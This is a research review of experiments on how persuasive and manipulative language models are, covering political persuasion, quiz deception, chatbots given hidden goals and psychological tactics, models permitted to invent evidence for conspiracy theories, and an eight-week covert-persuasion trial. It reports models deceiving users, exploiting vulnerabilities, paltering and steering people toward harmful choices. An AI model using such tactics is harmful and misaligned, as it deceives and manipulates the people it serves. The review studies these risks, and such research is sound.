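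Smaller studies had disagreed about whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers and found them not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, or from interaction. Their finding on interaction conflicts with the later result on conversation. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies of political advertisements and found that matching them to the reader's personality made them more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* tested the model against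 human debaters, with and without personal data about the other side. When it had the data, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without the data, it was not significantly more persuasive than people.

The small gain in the *Science* study is the best estimate for a short political conversation because the study had far more participants. But it measures only what a profile adds, and a chatbot without one can still adapt to a person's replies. None of the models had months of someone's confidences to draw on, as a companion app might, and a few demographic facts and a paragraph about bus fares reveal much less about what a person fears.

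### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The 2025 experiments compared AI with no persuasion, so they left open whether a skilled person could persuade as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants gave their view on one of ten British policy questions, then chatted by text with either a human or one of several leading models, without learning which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

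The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten questions. The best performers in every group except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
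|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

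The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance. (The 4.1-point lead in the table is over the AI in the same experiment, and the lead before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points.) Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

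Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of under two points.

In the last experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about the charity Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to it. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and their gifts were larger.

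These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the participants in the charity experiment got a new bonus to divide, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much the participants gave. The effect that lasted is some evidence of real persuasion, because people who had changed their ratings merely to please the researchers would have had little reason to maintain the change for months.

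### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates are usually harder to shift than opinions about policy, because people know more about candidates and care more. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes the US experiment, in which 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views.

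The chatbots had the most effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that Trump supporters moved nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were larger in Canada, at 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two candidates, and in Poland, at 9.5 and 6.3 points.

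These gaps overstate what one chatbot can do, because they compare people who heard opposing arguments and moved in opposite directions. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation. The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they argued for slightly more likely to say they would vote, mostly those who had not already been certain. There was no such effect overall in Canada.

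Rand (2025), *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, contains the abstracts of this study and the one in *Science*, both of which Rand senior-authored with others. According to the voter study's abstract, the effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually observed from video advertisements. The abstract also reports that in all three countries the chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, although nobody had told them to. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and their stated intentions may differ from how they vote.

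### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions, which have correct answers, unlike political opinions, so that they could see whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. People taking a ten-question quiz earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a partner who might be a human or an AI and who had instructions to push them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. The human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

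Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a human. They scored 82% when Claude argued for the right answer, 78% when a human did, and 70% when they worked alone. Claude was also better than the humans at talking people into wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans, although this comparison is weaker because the researchers tested DeepSeek separately and reused the human results from the first experiment.

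Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human partners but lost roughly a point with each question, while the humans held steady. The decline was steepest when Claude argued for wrong answers. Once quiz takers had felt sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. People apparently learn to discount a machine's advice after catching it in an error, but this requires them to know the answer to at least one of the questions.

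### Why earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, too small to distinguish from zero. The seven included early versions of the quiz study and the GPT-4 debate study.

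This doesn't contradict the *Science* study, which had no human persuaders, but it looks very different from the results against debaters and canvassers, probably for several reasons. Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search in May 2025. Seven of their 12 comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write fewer than 200 words. When a model and a person each write one short text, the model cannot use its speed or its ability to keep supplying material. The later experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in open-ended chats, with instructions to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in 2025.

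The results from the handicapped AI help to show how much each reason matters. Limits on length and speed brought leading models of late 2025 down to the level of coached champions, so format explains a good deal. But those champions shifted people's views about twice as far as ordinary online workers did. A recent model writing short messages would therefore still have beaten most people, which suggests that the models or their instructions had improved too.

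The 12 results behind the average of 0.02 also varied a lot, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues analyzed these differences statistically and found single messages about half a standard deviation less persuasive than conversations. This agrees with the later evidence, but the same analysis also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, and the researchers warn that it fits too many factors to too few results.

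### Is it the quantity of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to information density, the number of checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. An AI system can answer almost any objection with several relevant facts within seconds. In the 2025 experiments, strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

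The 2026 study strengthened the case that an AI's persuasiveness depends on how many claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the handicapped AI about 12. Participants rated the handicapped AI's arguments as much weaker and said they learned much less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Among human persuaders, too, the groups that made more claims persuaded more. After a statistical adjustment for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. However, each additional claim seems to add less when there are already many. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the reduction was about 4.

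The reason more claims are more persuasive is less clear. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Some of the evidence supports this last explanation, which would make persuasion much less rational than it looks. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

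Claims may not be the whole explanation, because neither project varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Telling a model to use facts may also change its tone and structure, and the handicap changed the length, speed and content of the messages together. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but this is a correlation, and messages with more claims usually have more words.

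The voter experiments gave mixed support to the idea that facts make chatbots more persuasive. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre then raised the share of people choosing him by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 when it could use facts. The restriction made no detectable difference to how people said they would vote when the chatbot argued for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

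Liu and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for the quiz. When they tested several features of the language together, Claude's use of words that express absolute conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", helped explain its advantage. Claude also wrote about five times as many words as its human rivals, but the amount of text did not significantly explain the advantage. Because a quiz question has one right answer, confidence may matter more there and the number of facts less. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 2026 study but found that the AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

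The techniques that change people's opinions may differ from those that get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. It found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at producing political action. In the charity experiment, Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve. But its lead over the canvassers in donors' ratings was largest for helping them plan the donation and for leading them from a small commitment to a larger one, which are sales techniques that a count of facts wouldn't measure.

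### People argue back less with an AI

Another explanation is that listeners respond differently to an AI than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue against their initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

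Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people described AI as having no real opinions, or as having a position fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. People who don't argue also don't rehearse their own reasons. If this account is right, the AI persuades partly because of what people believe about it, and the same words would persuade less if they were attributed to a human.

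Beliefs about AI can also make people more open to its messages. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That trust depends on the AI seeming neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who had been led to see it as partisan.

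Tomaino's finding can't fully explain why AI beat the debaters, since nobody told those participants which kind of partner they had. Many could have guessed it was an AI, though, when 300 words arrived in under a second. They rated the handicapped AI as more human-like than the unrestricted one. If that made them readier to argue with it, the handicap reduced persuasion partly by making the AI seem more human, and not only by limiting the claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

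### Persuasion under instructions

All these experiments measure efficacy, not propensity, so they are more relevant to hostile prompting than to autonomous subversion. It is harder to decide whether the models were manipulating anyone. Most had instructions to use facts and evidence, which sounds like rational persuasion, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. A rating from 0 to 100 doesn't show whether a participant was reasoning about an argument they could have tested or gave way because the arguments kept coming, which may not be reasoning. Experiments that tell a model to mislead people or exploit their weaknesses come closer to testing manipulation.

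The participants were also unusual in that they were paid to take part. Those in the *Science* study received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. The fee did get them to start, though, and outside a survey a chatbot would first have to get someone to discuss hospital funding with it. The partners in the 2026 study were strangers who communicated only by text. A friend, a doctor or a salesman talking in person might do better against an AI than a debating champion typing to a stranger.

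## Experiments in which the AI was told to mislead or exploit

Some researchers give a model a covert goal, a list of manipulative tactics or permission to lie, and then let it talk to volunteers who cannot see its instructions. These experiments are the closest laboratory equivalent of hostile prompting, in which someone such as a fraudster instructs a model to manipulate people.

### A covert goal, with and without orders to manipulate

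In the largest of these projects, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model told to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. Another talked to a model given only the goal and told not to deceive them. The third read six short cards that favoured one side.

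In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious funds, one steady and one risky, while the model promoted one of them. In the health studies, people chose between two fictitious food supplements, one stronger and riskier than the other.

The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Someone who leaned the other way counted as flipped only if they crossed the midpoint, so a person who went from 10 to 45 counted as unchanged.

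Participants could then sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus, which was real money as far as they knew. In the policy studies the bonus was £3, $3 or 180 rupees, and they could donate some of it to a campaign group. In finance they could stake a further sum on the strategy they had just chosen, and in health they could trade the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the share of participants who took each action, calculated from the counts in the paper.

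| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
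| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did. The effect was largest in finance, where the odds that a person's view strengthened were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards, and 3.5 times as high with the other version. Effects on behaviour were smaller. The money measure in finance is also ambiguous, because people staked their bonus on whichever strategy they had chosen, even if the model had argued against it.

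Telling the model to manipulate greatly changed what it wrote. In the policy conversations, another language model acting as judge found at least one of the eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and the maligning of other groups. Yet nine of the twelve outcomes did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

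The three exceptions were in finance, where the manipulative version strengthened more views, and in health, where it both strengthened and flipped more. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where none of the four outcomes differed, so the evidence that extra cues added nothing is most direct for policy. Nobody knows how many more cues the manipulative version used in finance or health.

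Health was also unusual in that the version with only a goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Participants rated that version's knowledge of health 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy, and found it repetitive. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to its instructions. The manipulative version scored 3.3, so it may have done better simply because it was better at conversation. The health cards were also more persuasive than the finance and policy cards, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group.

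These figures also include the effects of honest persuasion. Even when the model was told to manipulate, the judge found no manipulative cues in about 70% of the policy replies. A participant who moved money into the steady fund may have done so because the model explained the other fund's risks well. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. Both versions made a one-sided case in conversation, which probably accounts for most of their effect. That would fit the results of the openly persuasive experiments.

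Results also differed by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indians were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to make commitments and spend money. These comparisons pool people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, and the policies discussed differed by country. The results are a good reason not to assume that a British result holds in India, but they don't show that Indians are more or less vulnerable to AI.

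### Adding psychological tactics to a hidden motive

Sabour, Liu and colleagues also tested whether an AI with a hidden goal has more influence when it is given tactics, but they used a different control, an AI agent that tried to help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people considered three hypothetical situations each. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one best option and three that were harmful in different ways. For example, one fitness tracker was cheap at first but needed a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget.

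Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were given information about the participant's personality traits. The neutral agent was told to serve the user. The manipulative agent was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. It was also told to consider the user's vulnerabilities before replying. A third agent had the same instructions as the manipulative agent, plus a list of 11 tactics from psychology, including flattery, false urgency and gaslighting.

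In the financial situations, people shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had the tactics. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. These figures include people who had already chosen one harmful option before the conversation and then moved to another.

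The tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. The tactics may have made the agent slightly more effective in finance. People who talked to the agent with tactics ended up rating the best option 5.2 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among those who talked to the other manipulative agent, but that gap could be due to chance. In the emotional situations, the tactics made the agent less effective, if anything.

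Tactics may also make manipulation easier to notice. Nobody asked participants directly whether the agent had a hidden motive, but in the financial group, 13% of those with the plain manipulative agent and 29% of those whose agent had the tactics brought it up themselves. This difference, too, could be due to chance. In the emotional group, fewer than 10% mentioned it with either agent. Most people called the manipulative agents helpful.

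When the third agent could choose its tactics, it mostly chose pleasant ones. It most often associated the harmful option with happiness, in 30% of its financial replies and 46% of its emotional ones. It used guilt in 5% or less and urgency in 3% or less. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues, none of which covers the appeal to happiness.

### Whether more manipulative language has more effect

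Akbulut and colleagues found that conversations with more manipulative cues did not always change more minds. Participants were less likely to change their views or act as the model urged when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their views when it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

One explanation is that people recognise fear and guilt as pressure and resist them. Another is that the model turned to fear when a participant was already hard to persuade. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number they tested, so some may be due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, says only that some tactics may be more likely to lead to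 harm and that this needs further research.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* provides independent evidence that manipulative cues in a conversation should be measured separately from the conversation's effect on people. The researchers had 1,035 people in Britain and America ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive that was bad for the user, such as encouraging risky investment, and others had one that was good for the user. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the transcripts contained some information about belief change that the four methods did not capture.

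Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a smaller study, *When LLMs Manipulate*. They showed 120 people neutral and manipulative responses, generated in advance at three levels of intensity. Stronger manipulation was associated with higher scores on an index of vulnerability, and appeals to authority had the most effect. Some of the effect remained a week later.

This is weak evidence against the larger studies. Asif and colleagues recruited through academic mailing lists and online professional communities, and the responses could not adapt to the reader as a chatbot's would. Their index, which they devised themselves, combines compliance and trust with emotional reaction, so a more alarming message could score higher without changing anyone's decision. The paper gives the correlation between intensity and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The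 study does raise the possibility that intensity matters more in a single prepared message than in a conversation, where a model has time to persuade in other ways.

### Permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested lying more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker with internet access rated 91% of the theories false.

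The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and in the third, researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used leading models from four companies with their normal safeguards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the first version of the paper, covers only the three GPT-4o experiments, so accounts based on it leave out the newer models.

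| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

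When it was free to lie, GPT-4o was on average about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Its normal safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without them. The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, though earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in such groups. The gap of about 25 points between the two sides in the first two experiments doesn't depend on having a control group, because people were randomly assigned to a side.

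In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The averages do not show this difference. Persuading many people that a theory had some merit seems to have been easier than making them firm believers.

Requiring the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained almost as good at debunking them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points.

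The instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did comply, but the model kept 64% of the standard version's effect. It could still mislead by selecting which true statements to make, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a chatbot could tell someone who suspects a secret vaccine experiment about real experiments that governments once hid, and never mention the evidence on the vaccine itself. Checking its claims one at a time would not catch this. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average.

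Results from the newer models were similar. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, but it raised belief at least as much. This kind of persuasion did not require a high rate of false claims, just as persuasion in the policy studies did not require a high rate of manipulative cues.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, whereas the other three models did so in 88% to 97%. It mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose belief it had been told to raise. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

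An accuracy instruction in the system prompt would mainly help operators who want their chatbots to be honest, since a hostile operator would leave it out. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a developer can build a similar constraint into the model, where an operator's prompt is less likely to override it. But further training had removed the safeguards from the model used in the first experiment, and anyone able to retrain a model could try the same.

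### What happened after people had been misled

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory got a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, and then a fresh copy of GPT-4o with the whole transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after they talked to the chatbot, then fell to 10% after the correction.

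This is encouraging, but few victims of a real campaign would be corrected so soon or so precisely. They would also have to accept that someone had misled them, whereas the participants learned this from the researchers. The result shows that the new beliefs were not yet firmly held, but not whether a correction would still work after a month of repetition.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which was borderline statistically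 significant. Gemini produced no significant change.

People seem to have been more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they believed. That caution would limit the indirect harm done when misled people mislead others, but it offers less protection when the harm comes from a private act, such as voting or moving savings.

### Where the studies conflict

The effect sizes are hard to compare because the studies used different control groups. Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with one-sided cards, which makes its effect look smaller. Sabour and colleagues compared their manipulative agents with a neutral agent that steered people towards the best option, which makes the manipulative agents' effect look larger. Their 33-point gap in finance is between manipulative and helpful advisers, and would probably have been smaller if the control group had had no adviser.

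The studies conflict most clearly on how much an instruction to be honest limits a model. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to be accurate removed most of its power to promote conspiracy theories. Akbulut and colleagues gave their goal-only model a similar instruction, and on policy questions it did about as well as the version told to manipulate. The subject matter may explain the difference. There are good true arguments on both sides of a debate about facial recognition but far fewer for a false conspiracy theory, so a model promoting the theory loses more persuasive power by keeping to the truth. If so, accuracy instructions would protect people best against plain falsehoods and do little about one-sided advice on open questions.

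The term "goal only" also covers different things. Sabour and colleagues' plain manipulative agent was told to exploit the user's vulnerabilities and was not told to be honest, so it was closer to Akbulut and colleagues' manipulative version than to their goal-only one. Its success shows that a model can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics, but not that an innocent-looking business goal would have had the same effect.

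The evidence from two of the studies that people are easiest to manipulate about money is weaker than it looks. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, harmful shifts were more common in the financial situations even with the neutral agent, and the manipulative agent added 33 points there, compared with 30 in the emotional ones. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the finance cards were much worse than the others at strengthening views, so the model had an easier comparison to beat.

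Costello and colleagues have better evidence than Sabour and colleagues on who is most susceptible, because they could pool all four experiments. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while people who used AI often moved less. Political views and age made no reliable difference. Sabour and colleagues found a similar but non-significant link between trust in AI and harmful financial choices. They also found that people with low self-esteem made worse choices in the financial situations.

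### What research ethics rules out

For ethical reasons, participants could lose at most a small bonus. People might be more careful with their life savings, or less careful under the stress of a large decision.

The people most at risk are often missing from these experiments as well. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, to protect them, but a fraudster might look for such people.

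Ethics also limits how manipulative a model can be in experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran some conversations with a second model playing the participant, partly so that Gemini could behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with real people. In these conversations, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when told to and 22.3% when given only a goal, about twice the rates in conversations with volunteers. The researchers think the increase is probably because the simulated participants talked differently. Nobody knows how the more manipulative conversations would have affected a person.

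Debriefing makes it difficult to study lasting effects. Volunteers have a right to learn that a chatbot lied to them, and all three teams told them before they left. To find out how long an uncorrected false belief lasts, or whether someone acts on it weeks later, researchers would have to send people home still believing it. For the same reason, none of the teams could simulate an AI companion that exploits someone's loneliness for months.

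Consent may also affect the results. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. This warning may have made some participants warier than they would be at home, while others may have relaxed because they assumed a university would not let them come to harm.

Some of these limits may change. According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

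## Whether the effects hold outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people choose what to ask a chatbot and can stop reading whenever they like. A few research teams have tried to measure AI's influence under conditions closer to these.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the most direct test. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

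The researchers paid everyone in three groups to hold at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot, on any subject. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. After eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

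Under its secret instructions, the chatbot was to bring up basic income only when a conversation had already turned to a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and to argue its case in one or two sentences. A supporter of the policy who asked for help with a tax return might get the help and a passing remark about what basic income would cost. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into talk about money and work.

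| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question attitude scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

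The hypothetical vote counts everyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as voting for it and everyone else as voting against it. The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the attitude scale and not significant on the vote, where the margin of error runs from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points in favor of it.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of the group had come across the subject, so Velez and colleagues gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested topics. Without this help, even more people would have missed it. Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations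 and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

Limited exposure explains only part of the gap, though. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, they shifted by an average of 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the effect on the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the weaker effect on people who were exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

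The mentions were probably too brief to persuade. If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, two sentences cannot do much. A few more mentions did not help either. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade. The top third of the covert group later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the instructions had no more effect on the top third.

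Timing also favoured the open conversation, because its participants answered the questions straight afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have seen the last mention weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. People's choice of topics determined who was in this group, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment, but it suggests that some of the covert effect had faded before the final survey.

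Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle to persuasion. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later covert effect. The main difference was that everyone in the pilot had a reason to discuss the subject at some length.

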